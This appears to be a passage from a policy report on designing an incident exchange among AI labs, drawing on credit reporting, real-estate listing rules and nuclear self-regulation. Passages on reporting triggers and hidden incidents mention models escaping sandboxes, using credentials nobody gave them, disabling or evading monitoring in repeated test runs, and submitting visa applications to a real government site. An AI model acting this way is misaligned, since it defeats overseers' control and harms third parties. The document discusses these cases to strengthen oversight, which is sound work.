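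The FCA has left the review of the *Principles* to the industry but is handling coverage itself. It proposes that any firm sharing consumer credit data with one designated bureau must share all of it with every designated bureau. The first designated bureaus would be Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on approach to implementing remedies*. The rule was still a proposal when the consultation closed on 1 May. The duty would begin only once a firm shares with at least one bureau, so firms would still need reciprocity as a reason to start.

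### The American rule: accurate if supplied

Herman, Kaplan and Mueller (2020) explain in *Payment Amount Furnishing & Consumer Reporting*, a study for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), that under American law lenders generally decide whether to supply data and which facts to include. Those that do supply data must not report anything they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is inaccurate, and they must investigate when a borrower disputes an entry.

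*Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets* (Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, 2025) points out that a lender can buy what others have reported without reporting anything itself. Most lenders share anyway, partly because borrowers are more likely to repay a debt that appears on their credit record. But a lender that leaves out an awkward fact can still buy what the others report.

### Missing credit limits

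In the 1990s, card issuers rarely reported their customers' credit limits, which made those customers look riskier than they were.

Credit scores depend partly on utilisation, the proportion of available credit that a borrower is using. When an issuer left out a card's limit, the bureau used the highest balance recorded on the card instead. Suppose a customer has a limit of $10,000, has never owed more than $4,000 and now owes $2,000. The true utilisation is 20%, but the bureau would calculate 50%. Rivals might think the customer was under financial strain and not make an offer, while the customer's own issuer would know the true figure.

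Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad report that the bureaus threatened to restrict issuers' access to any bureau data unless the issuers reported credit limits. This threat, together with pressure from regulators, persuaded most issuers by the early 2000s. The rest complied only after the Federal Trade Commission made reporting limits compulsory. The researchers observed a small number of lenders start reporting them in November 2011.

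That late change let them measure the effect of hiding credit limits. They followed 1.09 million consumers and calculated the share of each consumer's total credit limit that the new reports revealed. They then compared consumers with high and low shares. Going from a share of zero to 100% raised a consumer's credit score by about 22 points after one quarter. It also led consumers to open 52% fewer new cards with the lenders that had been hiding limits and 46% more with other lenders.

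These figures describe an extreme case. Average exposure was 17%, so the effect on a typical consumer would have been about a sixth as large. Even so, customers moved towards rivals as soon as the rivals could see how good those customers were.

### Suppressed payment amounts

The second episode was larger, and nobody has reversed it. It concerned the amount a cardholder actually pays each month, as opposed to the balance or the minimum due. In TransUnion's data, the share of active card accounts with this information fell from 89.1% in November 2013 to 35.8% in December 2022. Herman and colleagues, using another set of credit records, found a fall from 88% in late 2013 to 40% in 2020. Over the same period, lenders reported actual payments on a growing share of their car loans and mortgages, reaching nearly all of them by 2022.

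Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad trace the fall to "trended data", which the bureaus began to sell in 2013. It combined past balances and payments to estimate how much people spent on their cards and how much debt they carried from month to month. For example, two people might each have a card bill of $3,000. One pays the minimum and owes interest on the rest, while the other pays in full and spends another $3,000 the next month, which earns the issuer fees from shops. They could look identical on the old reports, but any lender could buy trended data to tell them apart and decide whom to send an offer.

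The researchers tested whether this threatened the issuers. Adding payment histories to a statistical model raised the share of variation it explained in ten-year fee income, minus the cost of rewards, from 12.9% to 16.9%. For total card profit, the share rose only from 19.2% to 20.0%. Payment histories hardly helped to predict profits on car loans or personal loans, which may explain why lenders kept reporting payments on those loans. The issuers that stopped reporting also had more to lose, because their customers spent 31% more than those of issuers that carried on, after adjusting for credit scores.

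Issuers gave similar reasons. In May 2022 the CFPB wrote to the chief executives of six large card companies, and it published its findings the following February (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB issues findings on suppression of actual payment data*, 2023). According to the CFPB's *Why the largest credit card companies are suppressing actual payment data*, the responses suggested that companies withheld the amounts so that rivals would find it harder to make better offers to their more profitable and less risky customers. One large company stopped supplying the amounts first, and others soon followed. A few said that supplying data their rivals no longer supplied would put them at a "competitive disadvantage".

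None of the six planned to start reporting the amounts voluntarily, and the CFPB's letters and publicity didn't change their minds. People in the industry told Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad that the bureaus' old threat would no longer work, because nobody would believe a bureau would cut off the big card issuers over payment amounts. One lender said it might share if access became "give-to-get", but the bureaus were unwilling to restrict a product they could sell more widely. An incident exchange would face the same conflict if its operator depended on selling access to firms that contribute nothing.

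The bureaus also launched trended data in Britain and Canada, where lenders kept reporting payments. Britain has reciprocity, a ban on using the data for marketing, and a cap on the fees that make big spenders so profitable. Canada has no reciprocity rule, but it doesn't let lenders use the data to market cards to individuals. Canada's experience suggests that limits on use can protect a pool even without reciprocity, though three countries are too few to settle whether reciprocity would have prevented the collapse. PERC (2014), in a study of sharing fuller credit files, also noted that rules against using the files for marketing can reduce poaching.

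Labs would probably leave out different facts for much the same reason. A lab might readily report that a model had escaped from a sandbox but omit which safeguard had failed or which customer had been using the model. An exchange can leave the customer's name out of the record because it is seldom necessary, but the record must include the cause.

### Why a quota invites trivial reports

An exchange could require each lab to submit the same number of reports, give the same amount of detail, or report equally promptly. Or it could require each lab to disclose everything above a certain severity. To compare these rules, imagine two labs. In a year, the large one records 1,000 incidents and near misses, of which 10 are serious, 90 moderate and 900 minor. The small one records 20, of which one is serious, four are moderate and 15 are minor.

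Suppose each lab must submit 30 reports a year. A small lab with fewer than 30 incidents can't comply unless it splits some of them into several reports. A large lab can comply by reporting 30 minor incidents and withholding all its serious ones.

A lab that earns the same credit for every report would have good reason to submit only minor ones. Say that a minor report takes two hours to write and does the lab no harm. A serious one takes 100 hours, and the lab expects to lose the equivalent of another 1,000 to leaks and lawsuits. Thirty minor reports would take 60 hours. Replacing one of them with a serious report would add the equivalent of 1,098 hours and earn no extra credit. If all members reason this way, the operator will receive plenty of reports but learn almost nothing from them.

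Giving serious reports more points doesn't fix the quota. If a minor report earns one point, a serious one must earn more than 550 before it becomes the cheaper way to collect points. But at 551 points, one serious report would satisfy a quota of 30 points a year for 18 years. Raising the quota to 5,510 points would make the large lab report all ten of its serious incidents, but the small lab has only one, which would earn a tenth of its quota. Members would also have a strong incentive to describe minor incidents as serious.

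A percentage quota looks fairer, but the operator would have to know how many incidents each lab had in total, and a lab could reduce its obligation by looking for incidents less carefully. A quota based on revenue or computing power would avoid that problem, but it would require more incident reports from a large lab even if that lab had made its models safer. The operator can still use counts to notice when a member stops reporting, but shouldn't use them to decide what that member can read.

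### Matching detail and speed

A rule of equal depth would follow the British system of levels. An incident exchange might have three:

- A notice gives the date, the type of system, what the model did and how serious it was.
- An account adds the sequence of events, how the lab noticed, and which safeguards failed or worked.
- An analysis explains the cause and the fix, and includes a test that other labs can run on their own models.

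A lab that supplied only notices would receive only notices. This rule would suit a small lab, which could earn full access by properly analysing its one serious incident. In a year with no serious incidents, it could submit a nil return, as the new mortgage lender does. A large lab might complain that it supplies ten analyses and receives one. The exchange could reduce the imbalance by requiring every member that receives a test to run it and report the result. The large lab would then learn whether its problem was specific to its own models.

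The operator can enforce depth fairly easily, because it can see when a lab has left part of a form blank. The CFPB found that card issuers reported actual payments for nearly all their accounts or for none, so those that withheld the data were just as easy to spot. But requiring depth doesn't control which incidents a lab reports, so the large lab could write ten excellent analyses of harmless incidents and still qualify to receive everything.

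Applying levels to safety information is also riskier than applying them to credit data. A bank that loses access to credit data makes worse loans, but a lab that loses access to an analysis may release a model with a dangerous flaw that another lab has already fixed. Urgent warnings should therefore go to every member, with the fuller accounts and analyses reserved for those that contribute them. The drawback is that the more useful the warnings are, the less a lab loses by holding back its own analyses. SCOR's overdraft exception has a similar drawback, since it lets banks use scores built from data they don't share.

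Under a rule of equal timeliness, a lab that took 90 days to report an incident would receive other labs' reports 90 days late. Speed matters because a warning can stop a rival from releasing a model with the same flaw only if it arrives before the release. But a large lab probably has investigators on call, while a small one may have a single engineer who is also trying to fix the problem. Very short deadlines would put small labs at a disadvantage and encourage all labs to send thin or mistaken reports. A short notice within days and an analysis within a few months would be more realistic. Both deadlines should run from when staff first notice the incident, because otherwise a lab could delay its report by putting off the investigation.

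### Disclosure above a threshold

If members must report every incident above a set severity, the requirement adjusts to each lab's size without a quota. A large lab with ten serious incidents must report all ten, while a small lab with one must report only that one. Neither benefits from sending minor reports or has to come up with incidents it didn't have.

Everything then depends on where the threshold lies and who applies it. The large lab has 90 moderate incidents, and it will be tempted to put some of its serious ones among them. If the rule refers to "significant" incidents, each lab will decide what is significant, much as British lenders decide whether their own data is accurate enough to share. Concrete triggers leave less room for this. A lab might have to report whenever a model:

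- acted on a real system outside its test or its assigned task;
- used credentials or permissions that nobody had given it;
- disabled or evaded monitoring;
- caused injury, financial loss or exposure of private data.

Only the last of these triggers depends on actual harm. A threshold based on harm alone would exclude most near misses. Anthropic's visa applications, for example, would have met the first trigger even though the State Department processed none of them.

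Repeated tests could also trigger far too many reports. If a model tries to disable its monitoring in 3,000 runs of one test, the lab should file one report that describes the behaviour and gives the number of attempts and runs. It should file another only if the behaviour changes or appears somewhere new.

| Rule | Large lab | Small lab | Easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal volume (30 reports) | Complies with minor reports alone | Can't comply honestly | Send trivial reports or split incidents |
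| Equal depth | Chooses which incidents to analyse | Complies with one full analysis | Analyse harmless incidents and omit serious ones |
| Equal timeliness | Meets short deadlines easily | May miss them for lack of staff | Send thin reports or delay the investigation |
| Full disclosure above a threshold | Reports all 10 serious incidents | Reports its one | Classify serious incidents as moderate |

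The threshold is the best basis for the rule because it is the only one of the four that requires a lab to report its worst incidents. It should be combined with two of the others, a standard of depth and a deadline, because otherwise a lab could describe each serious incident in one sentence or wait a year to report it. Reporting minor incidents can remain voluntary. A lab with nothing to report should still submit a nil return each quarter, signed by a senior executive, so that someone is accountable for the claim that there was nothing to report.

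### Two changes to the lenders' rule

SCOR's three-month grace period would be risky in an incident exchange, because a lab could join, read the whole archive and leave before its first report was due. A lender that did this with credit records would soon need fresh ones, but a lesson about why a safeguard failed can stay useful for years. The exchange should therefore ask for a new member's past serious incidents before opening the archive, much as PayNet required lenders to hand over their old files. Two years of records might be enough, since older models may have little in common with current ones.

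The other change is that a large company's duty to report should cover the whole company, including internal tests and models it hasn't released. A credit bureau can give a bank full data for its card decisions and only default data for its mortgage decisions, but a lab's engineers can't confine what they learn about a coding agent's failure to coding agents. If a company could join with only one product, it would use the exchange's lessons everywhere while reporting failures from only one part of its business.

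The operator would see only what labs chose to send. It could reject a form with a blank field or follow up on a late analysis, but it couldn't tell from the forms alone whether a lab reported no incidents because it was careful or because it had decided not to disclose them.

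## Stop members from holding back their most valuable information

An American real estate brokerage that hides a home from its rivals has a better chance of finding the buyer itself and earning fees from both sides of the sale. Multiple listing services therefore don't let members choose which homes to share. They set deadlines for entering homes and penalise members that miss them. Opponents have fought these rules in court since 2020, and at the start of December 2026 one brokerage, Compass, was a party to 18 federal lawsuits about them.

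### How a listing service polices its members

A brokerage's duty to share begins when a seller signs a contract giving it the exclusive right to sell a home. EBRD's *Listing Procedure*, the rulebook of one listing service, requires the brokerage to enter the home within three days of the last signature, or of the contract's start date if that is later. The rule covers vacant lots and residential buildings of up to four units in the service's area.

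In return, the brokerage can use the whole database and display other members' listings on its own website through a data feed. Each listing also carried an offer of commission to the buyer's agent until a legal settlement ended the practice in 2024. The National Association of Realtors (NAR), the trade body that writes model rules for many of the services, reminds members that they accepted the rules when they joined.

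Each service enforces its own rules. Its staff can compare the database with property websites, and rival agents have good reason to report a home they have seen advertised but can't find in the database. Claims Journal's *Compass Sues Multiple Listing Services, Upping Antitrust Row* (2026) lists the possible penalties as fines, suspension and expulsion. A member can generally contest a penalty at a hearing, often before a panel of other brokers. Fines vary by service. At California Regional MLS (CRMLS), the state's largest, they can reach $15,000, according to The Deal Doctor's *One Judge, 18 Lawsuits* (2026), a mortgage lender's account of the dispute.

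Whether a $15,000 fine is enough depends on the price of the home. PBS reports that brokerages have long used private listings to represent both buyer and seller. Suppose a brokerage earns 2.5% of the price for each side it represents, and hiding a home makes it 30 percentage points more likely to represent both. On an $800,000 home, the second fee is $20,000, so hiding the home gains the brokerage $6,000 on average. A $15,000 fine outweighs that gain if the service catches more than 40% of hidden homes. On a $3 million home, the average gain is $22,500, so the fine would be too small even if the service caught every case. A capped fine is therefore least effective for the most expensive homes, and a fixed fine in an incident exchange would have the same weakness, because a lab has most to gain by hiding its worst incident.

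### The Clear Cooperation Policy

The duty to share has always had an exception for sellers who want privacy. Under NAR's model rules, a seller can refuse to let the service distribute the listing, which is then called an office exclusive. The brokerage still files the listing with the service, along with a certificate signed by the seller, but other members don't see it. Some brokerages also kept homes off the services while advertising them to chosen buyers or through private networks, which is called pocket listing.

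In November 2019, NAR's board voted by a large majority for the Clear Cooperation Policy (De Vita, 2019, *NAR Board Passes Pocket Listings Policy*). The policy took effect on 1 January 2020, and local services had until 1 May to adopt it (*Understanding the MLS Clear Cooperation Policy*, 2020).

Under the National Association of Realtors' published rule, a brokerage must submit a home to the shared listing database within one business day of marketing it to the public. Public marketing includes yard signs, flyers in windows, websites, mass emails, and networks shared by several brokerages. If a brokerage puts up a sign on Tuesday, it must submit the home by the end of Wednesday, even if the ordinary filing deadline is later. MARIS, a regional listing service, found that "one business day" confused people and changed the deadline to the same calendar day, with extra time for yard signs.

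NorthstarMLS, the main listing service in Minnesota, explains that once a home is publicly marketed, neither the seller nor the brokerage can opt out of the policy, even if the seller wants privacy. NAR reasons that a brokerage that advertises a home has evidently decided that its client would benefit from other agents' help.

But the brokerage can promote an office exclusive among its own agents. At NorthstarMLS, an agent can also discuss it one-to-one with an agent from another firm, under certain conditions. The exception for in-house promotion favours large firms, because a brokerage with 5,000 agents can show a home to all of them and their buyers, while one with five agents can reach very few people. If the small brokerage joins a private network with 50 others to reach as many buyers as the large one, the policy treats that as public marketing.

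Office exclusives were rare at first. Bright MLS, which covers Washington, Philadelphia and the surrounding region, found that they made up less than 2% of its listings in 2020, according to Inman (2021). About 63% of them eventually sold through the service.

In March 2025 NAR kept the policy but gave sellers a new option. A brokerage can enter a home in the database, where other members can see it, while the seller delays its appearance on the public websites that the service supplies with listings. Each service sets the length of the delay. RISMedia (2025), a property news site, reported that services had until 30 September 2025 to adopt the option. During the delay the brokerage can advertise the home on its own website, and a NAR source told RISMedia that it should generally be able to use other websites and social media too. Unlike a pocket listing, the option lets a seller avoid publicity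 without hiding the home from rival agents.

NAR has since handed more of the decisions to local services. Real Estate News' *NAR’s pre-market guidance stresses broker responsibility* (2026) reports that NAR repealed or loosened several national rules in November 2025 and, in its July 2026 guidance, called enforcement "the responsibility of the local MLS". The Clear Cooperation Policy remained in NAR's rulebook in 2026, but HousingWire columnist Darryl Davis wrote that it "punishes the small and ignores the large", with brokerages ignoring it on a large scale and services quietly declining to enforce it.

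### Compass's private listings

The large firm Davis mostly had in mind is Compass, the biggest residential brokerage in the country. Compass markets many homes in three stages. It first shows a home only to its own agents, then advertises it as "coming soon" on its own website, and finally enters it in the local listing service. The first stage fits the exception for office exclusives. The second is public marketing, so under the Clear Cooperation Policy Compass would have one business day to enter the home in the listing service. RISMedia (2025) reports that in July 2025 Compass announced it would decide market by market whether its brokers had to meet any particular deadline.

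Compass's first big court fight was with Northwest MLS in Washington State, which is independent of NAR and has stricter rules. The service briefly cut off Compass's data feed in April 2025 for allegedly breaking those rules, and Compass filed an antitrust suit the same month. Northwest MLS accused Compass of trying to free ride and later countersued. Williams (2026) reports in *Compass, NWMLS Reach Settlement in Bitter Private Listing Lawsuit* that the two settled on 31 August 2026. The service created a "First Look" status for homes that Compass would have called "coming soon". During First Look, sellers can hold showings and accept offers, but the public can't see price cuts or how long the home has been for sale. The service still bans listings that only one firm's agents can see.

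In September 2026, Compass wrote to listing services in the rest of the country, demanding that they stop penalising agents who publicly marketed office exclusives. CRMLS sued first, in early October, asking a court in New York to declare its rules lawful, and OneKey, New York's largest service, joined it. Six more services filed a similar suit on 21 October, and a seventh joined them a week later. Compass sued CRMLS in California on 16 October and 15 other services on 12 November. On 23 November, sixteen services asked a panel of federal judges to put all 18 cases before one judge for the pretrial stages. Compass argues that each service writes its own rules and should defend them in its local court.

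### Older lawsuits and the case against Zillow

The earlier challenges came from small companies whose business was private listings. One of them, PLS.com, ran a network where agents from different brokerages shared these listings. The Clear Cooperation Policy counted the network as public marketing, so any home that appeared there had to go into the local listing service within a day, and PLS.com could no longer offer its users anything exclusive. It sued NAR and three large listing services in 2020, and a judge dismissed the case in February 2021. The Ninth Circuit appeals court revived it the following year, according to *Leading Network for Marketing Pocket Real Estate Listings Prevails Before Ninth Circuit*, an announcement by PLS.com's own lawyers at Jenner & Block. The ruling let PLS.com try to prove its case but didn't establish that the policy was unlawful.

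The three services settled in January 2024, and CRMLS said it had made no policy changes as part of the deal. PLS.com dropped its claim against NAR but kept the right to refile it, and did so in July 2025. A jury trial is set for 27 September 2027, according to Garza's *Supreme Court Denies Review in REX Suit* (2025). The two sides were still arguing over documents in June 2026, and by then the PLS.com listing platform had closed, according to Williams's *NAR Demands Rival Association Docs, Communications In Lawsuit* (2026).

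Top Agent Network, another private listing company, sued within days of the policy taking effect. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, a judge allowed its case to proceed too, but the company dropped it in January 2025, again keeping the right to refile. Inman's *Lawsuit Between NAR, Top Agent Network Dismissed — Again* (2025) quotes a joint statement that the pause would let NAR keep considering the policy's future. Two months later, NAR added the option to delay public marketing.

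Compass also sued Zillow, the property website, over a ban that resembled the Clear Cooperation Policy. Zillow had decided not to show homes that agents advertised publicly without promptly entering them in a listing service. Sellers want their homes on Zillow, so exclusion could hurt a brokerage more than a fine would. In February 2026 a judge denied Compass an injunction against the ban, according to HousingWire's *Clear Cooperation*.

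Relying on Zillow had a drawback because Zillow has its own commercial interests. On 5 May 2026, Zillow and a competing website announced that they would both show Zillow's pre-market listings. Three days later, Compass ended all its direct listing feeds to Zillow. On 12 May, Zillow sued Compass and Midwest Real Estate Data (MRED), the Chicago listing service, alleging a group boycott, an agreement among competitors not to deal with another firm. In July, a federal judge heard two days of argument over Zillow's request for an injunction (Lounsberry, 2026, *What we learned from Zillow’s courtroom clash with Chicago MLS and Compass*).

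None of the lawsuits over compulsory submission had produced a verdict by December 2026, so a designer can't yet tell whether courts will uphold such a rule.

### Who benefits from compulsory sharing

The services mainly argue that withholding listings ruins the shared database for everybody. The six that sued in October told the court that the database would become incomplete and lose its value if brokers could search it for their buyers "while simultaneously withholding their own listings" (Williams, 2026, *Six MLSs Sue Compass, Seeking to Block Lawsuits and Affirm Rules*). They also say the rules protect small brokerages and give every buyer a fair chance.

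Private listings seem to be a problem for buyers without connections. In a Consumer Federation of America survey of housing counsellors (2026), 46% reported that first-time buyers struggled with private listings at least sometimes. The survey recorded the counsellors' impressions, so it doesn't show how many buyers missed a home.

Compass replies that homeowners should decide how to market their homes, without rival brokerages using a listing service to decide for them. It points out that seven of the 25 largest services already let agents publicly market office exclusives without a fine, and says the problems critics predict haven't appeared there. PLS.com's experience supports a different criticism, that compulsory sharing protects the existing pool as well as the public, because a new database has trouble attracting users if every home in it must also appear in the old one.

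The largest study of which approach gets sellers more money, by Bright MLS (2024) and Drexel University, compared over a million sales made inside and outside Bright's database between 2019 and early 2023. After statistical adjustments, homes listed in the database sold for 17.5% more, a difference of nearly $54,000 in 2022, HousingWire reports. Bright took part in the study and earns its money from the database, so it had an interest in the result.

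The study's design is a bigger problem because sellers chose whether to list. Sales outside the database can include a parent selling to a child or an owner taking quick cash for a house that needs repairs. Such homes would probably have sold for less anyway, and statistical adjustments can't remove differences that the data don't record. Bright's earlier comparison of its own listings with office exclusives found a 16.84% gap in median prices, but that gap may also reflect different kinds of homes.

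A study from March 2026 found the opposite. Davis quotes Darren Hayunga of the University of Georgia, who estimated that pocket listings sold for 1.7% more and suggested that their sellers avoided the discount that comes with haggling on the open market. The two results differ too much for either to settle the question. Even if Hayunga is right that sellers gain, pocket listings hurt buyers who never see the home and other agents, who have a less complete database to search.

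A lab's customers are in the same position as the sellers. A bank whose AI agent went wrong may want the lab to keep the incident private, but the exchange should let the bank withhold no more than its name. A brokerage advises the seller who signs the certificate and can steer them towards signing. A lab could similarly put a confidentiality clause in every customer's contract and then cite it as a reason not to report.

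### When one member can do without the pool

A listing service can easily discipline a small brokerage. A firm with 5% of the homes for sale sees the other 95% by joining, and the other members lose little if it leaves. A firm with 40% sees only another 60% by joining, and the other members lose sight of 40% of the homes if it leaves. The large firm can therefore resist a fine by threatening to leave, and expelling it would hurt the other members.

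Compass has used this kind of strength to sue the services and to negotiate privately with many of them, and a number changed their rules or stopped enforcing them, as Williams (2026) recounts in *The Morning After*. The services' trade council had to start a legal defence fund, which had nearly $1 million in pledges by late October.

Compass has also supported a different pool, MRED, which opened to agents nationwide in April 2026. All its participating agents can see its network of private listings, whichever brokerage they work for. Compass offered to pay the subscriptions of up to 100,000 of its agents. Davis accepts that MRED's rules are cooperative, but worries about what happens when one brokerage pays for so many of a service's users and supplies so many of its private listings. In an August letter to both organisations, a senator warned of a two-tier market in which insiders pay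 for access to homes (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

Compass's rivals responded by planning their own pool, a national platform for sharing listings called Open Real Estate, which they intend to start in 2027. Its founders include four of the largest brokerages. Buyers' agents may then have to search several incomplete databases where they once searched one.

An exchange between AI labs would begin in this position, because there are only a few leading labs and each would be a large member. In the earlier example of uneven experience, one lab supplied two-thirds of the records. If it left, the others would lose most of what they had joined to read. Compass could end its feeds to Zillow in a day. Labs could reduce the damage from a departure by agreeing at the start that the operator keeps every record already submitted, and that a lab must give a year's notice and keep reporting until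 it leaves.

A compromise like First Look may also keep a reluctant lab in the exchange. The lab would file a new incident with the operator on time, so the pool would still be complete, but could ask the operator to withhold the technical details from rivals for, say, 30 days while the lab fixed the flaw. If other labs' models were likely to have the same flaw, the operator would still warn those labs.

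### Why a hidden incident is harder to find

The Clear Cooperation Policy relies on a brokerage's own advertisements as evidence. A brokerage has to advertise a home to sell it to the public, and the advertisement shows rivals that the home is for sale. They can then check the database to see whether the brokerage has shared the listing. An office exclusive promoted in-house produces no public advertisement, and the policy exempts it.

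A lab can benefit from hiding an incident, and outsiders may have little chance of discovering it. If a model breaks out of a sandbox and engineers shut it down an hour later, the only evidence may be a log file and a few employees' memories. Anthropic's visa applications did reach a government website, but an official who receives a false application can't easily tell that it came from a model under test.

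An exchange can still borrow one idea from the office exclusive, which the brokerage must file with the service even though other members won't see it. Labs could also have to file every serious incident with the operator, including any they wanted to keep from rivals. The operator would decide whether a lab's reason for withholding an incident was good enough. If an incident that a lab hadn't filed later came to light, nobody would need to argue about whether it had been too sensitive to share, because the lab should have filed it anyway.

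The operator would then need other ways to discover incidents that a lab hadn't filed:

| Source of evidence | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Incidents in a lab's records that it didn't report | Incidents that never entered the records, or in systems the auditor can't inspect |
| Preserved logs | What a model did, and whether anyone later deleted or changed the record | Systems that keep no logs, and what staff knew or decided |
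| Reports from affected third parties | Actions on other people's systems | Internal tests, and damage that victims don't notice or can't trace to a model |
| Confidential staff channels | Incidents that managers decided not to report | Incidents that staff didn't recognise, or that so few people know about that a report would identify its author |
| Tests run by the operator | Behaviour in a released model that the lab should have noticed and reported | Unreleased models, and failures that depend on a lab's internal tools |

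The exchange should first require members to keep logs of model actions for a fixed period, perhaps two years, because auditors can't check records that a lab has deleted. It should also require them to store a copy that the team responsible for the model can't alter. Full logs may contain customers' data and trade secrets, so they can stay at the lab. The operator needs only a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents, to check later that nobody has changed it. But the fingerprint can't show whether the lab recorded everything.

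Auditors would also have to choose where to look. Suppose a lab ran 200,000 tests in a year and hid ten serious incidents among them. An auditor who read 2,000 runs at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten. If the lab's own monitoring had raised an alert on 1,000 runs, including eight of the ten, an auditor who read 200 of those at random would have about an 83% chance of finding at least one. Auditors should start with alerts, engineers' bug reports and unexplained shutdowns, although they would probably still miss the two incidents that raised no alert.

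The companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors, who could do some of this work, but only if their contracts let them compare a lab's logs with its filings and tell the operator about any gap. Each lab also chooses and pays its own auditor, who may hesitate to report a gap for fear of losing the client. The exchange could reduce this problem by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.

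The operator could publish an address where website owners, hosting companies and security researchers could report suspicious activity, and then ask each member to check whether one of its models was responsible. Because third parties can report only what they recognise, this would work best for incidents that extend beyond the lab, such as the Hugging Face breach. Staff could report more of what happens inside a lab, but only if they can contact the operator directly and their confidentiality agreements expressly allow it. Employees who own shares in the lab may still prefer to stay silent.

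Combining these methods helps, but least with the incidents that are easiest to hide. Suppose that auditors have a 30% chance of finding a hidden incident, third parties 20% and staff 15%, all independently. Together they would find about 52%, more than the 37.5% at which the ordinary lab kept sharing in the earlier game. For an incident inside an internal test, third parties would see nothing and the chance would fall to about 40%. If the lab had also kept no logs of the test, the auditors would find nothing either, leaving only the 15% chance that an employee spoke up. Because a lab could otherwise protect itself by keeping no records, the operator should treat missing logs as a separate breach, with a penalty as heavy as the one for hiding a serious incident.

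## Put a sanction behind candid reports of failure

Catching a lab that has hidden an incident achieves little if the lab faces no consequences. Two American industries set up voluntary safety bodies after disasters but treated members that fell short very differently. Nuclear power companies let the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspect and rate their plants. Chemical manufacturers let each company assess itself under Responsible Care, a programme they launched in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

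INPO is a voluntary body, but it also has two backstops, outside parties whose power gives plants a reason to meet its demands. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can shut a plant down, and the industry's jointly owned insurer can charge a badly run plant higher premiums.

### How one plant's failure changes the others

INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO has 22 members, including every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States.

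When something goes wrong, the plant must file a report by a deadline that depends on the event's priority. For the highest-priority events, the plant must file a preliminary record within six business days of discovery. Reports on the next group are due within about a month. For the rest, the plant has 90 days to file a complete record. Other members can read even the preliminary records on a secure website.

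INPO's analysts screen each record and decide whether other plants could have the same problem. If so, they may issue a report at one of four levels. The top two levels contain recommendations that every member must act on. The lower two describe important events or trends, and members decide for themselves what to do. When INPO's inspectors next visit a plant, they check whether its response to the compulsory recommendations has worked.

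In 2016, for example, INPO noticed a rise in events caused by weak basic skills among control-room staff. Over the next two years, its teams made more than 20 visits to the plants behind the trend to watch crews in training and at work. It also issued a top-level report to the whole industry. INPO says the improvement has lasted.

An incident exchange could use the same division. Labs would read most records for information, but the operator would turn a few into required fixes, and any member that couldn't make one would have to explain why. The published principles of the proposed SAFE exchange don't require anyone to act on its findings.

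### Inspections, scores and a ranking

Each plant receives a major visit about every two years. The visits alternate between a full peer review, traditionally by 18 to 25 specialists, and a smaller inspection whose size depends on how well the plant is doing. The teams, which include employees of other power companies, watch crews handle simulated emergencies, observe maintenance and look at how managers respond to problems. The plant gets an overall score from 1 to 5, and the company's chief executive hears the results in person.

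Between visits, INPO's staff watch each plant's data for signs of decline. A plant that worries them gets more frequent attention and, if necessary, a recovery plan. The industry lends INPO people for this work. About a third of its technical staff are on loan for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected another 650 people to help on short assignments in 2025.

Members keep the details of each plant's inspection private, but Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at INPO's yearly conference where their chief executives see a ranking from best to worst. An executive near the bottom has to face competitors and colleagues who have seen the same list.

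If a company still won't act, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

### The insurer and the regulator

These steps would be easier to ignore if they stayed inside INPO. Members have told it to send its inspection reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, their mutual insurer, and the results affect their premiums. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, argues that it would be almost impossible for an American plant to get insurance without belonging to INPO.

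INPO's relationship with the NRC is more delicate, because plant staff might stop talking frankly if they thought every remark would reach a regulator. When INPO finds something the law requires a company to report, it first tells the company, which can then report it. If the company doesn't, INPO accepts a duty to make sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) notes that INPO had twice gone further by showing the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC carried out its own inspections and ordered one shutdown. INPO's reports otherwise stay confidential, and a campaign group sued to see some of them and lost.

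Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows what can happen when INPO relies on persuasion alone. For several years in the 1980s, INPO criticised the way Philadelphia Electric managed the plant, but the company didn't fix the problems. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The company worked on a recovery plan, but in January 1988 INPO warned that its management still hadn't changed its basic approach. The company's chairman and president both left that year, and the NRC let the plant restart in 1989.

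INPO's private criticism therefore failed for years, while the top managers left within about a year of the shutdown. But the shutdown may not have been the only cause, because without INPO's warning the directors might have retrained the control-room staff and kept the executives.

The regulator can also fail. In the autumn of 2001, NRC inspectors feared that parts of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had corroded and prepared an emergency order to shut it down. According to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, the NRC's inspector general found that senior officials held the order back, partly to protect the plant's finances. When workers examined the reactor the following February, they found a hole the size of a football in its steel vessel. INPO had not prevented the problem either, and it began special visits to look for this type of corrosion in 2003.

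### Responsible Care's promises

The chemical industry wanted to repair its reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, its main trade body, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Companies accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Each year they sent in an assessment of their own progress, signed by the chief executive.

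The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but let them choose how and by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

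King and Lenox tested whether self-regulation works without sanctions. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the government, weighted by toxicity. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit and measured how far each plant was above or below that level. They averaged these scores across each firm's plants and tracked the averages over time.

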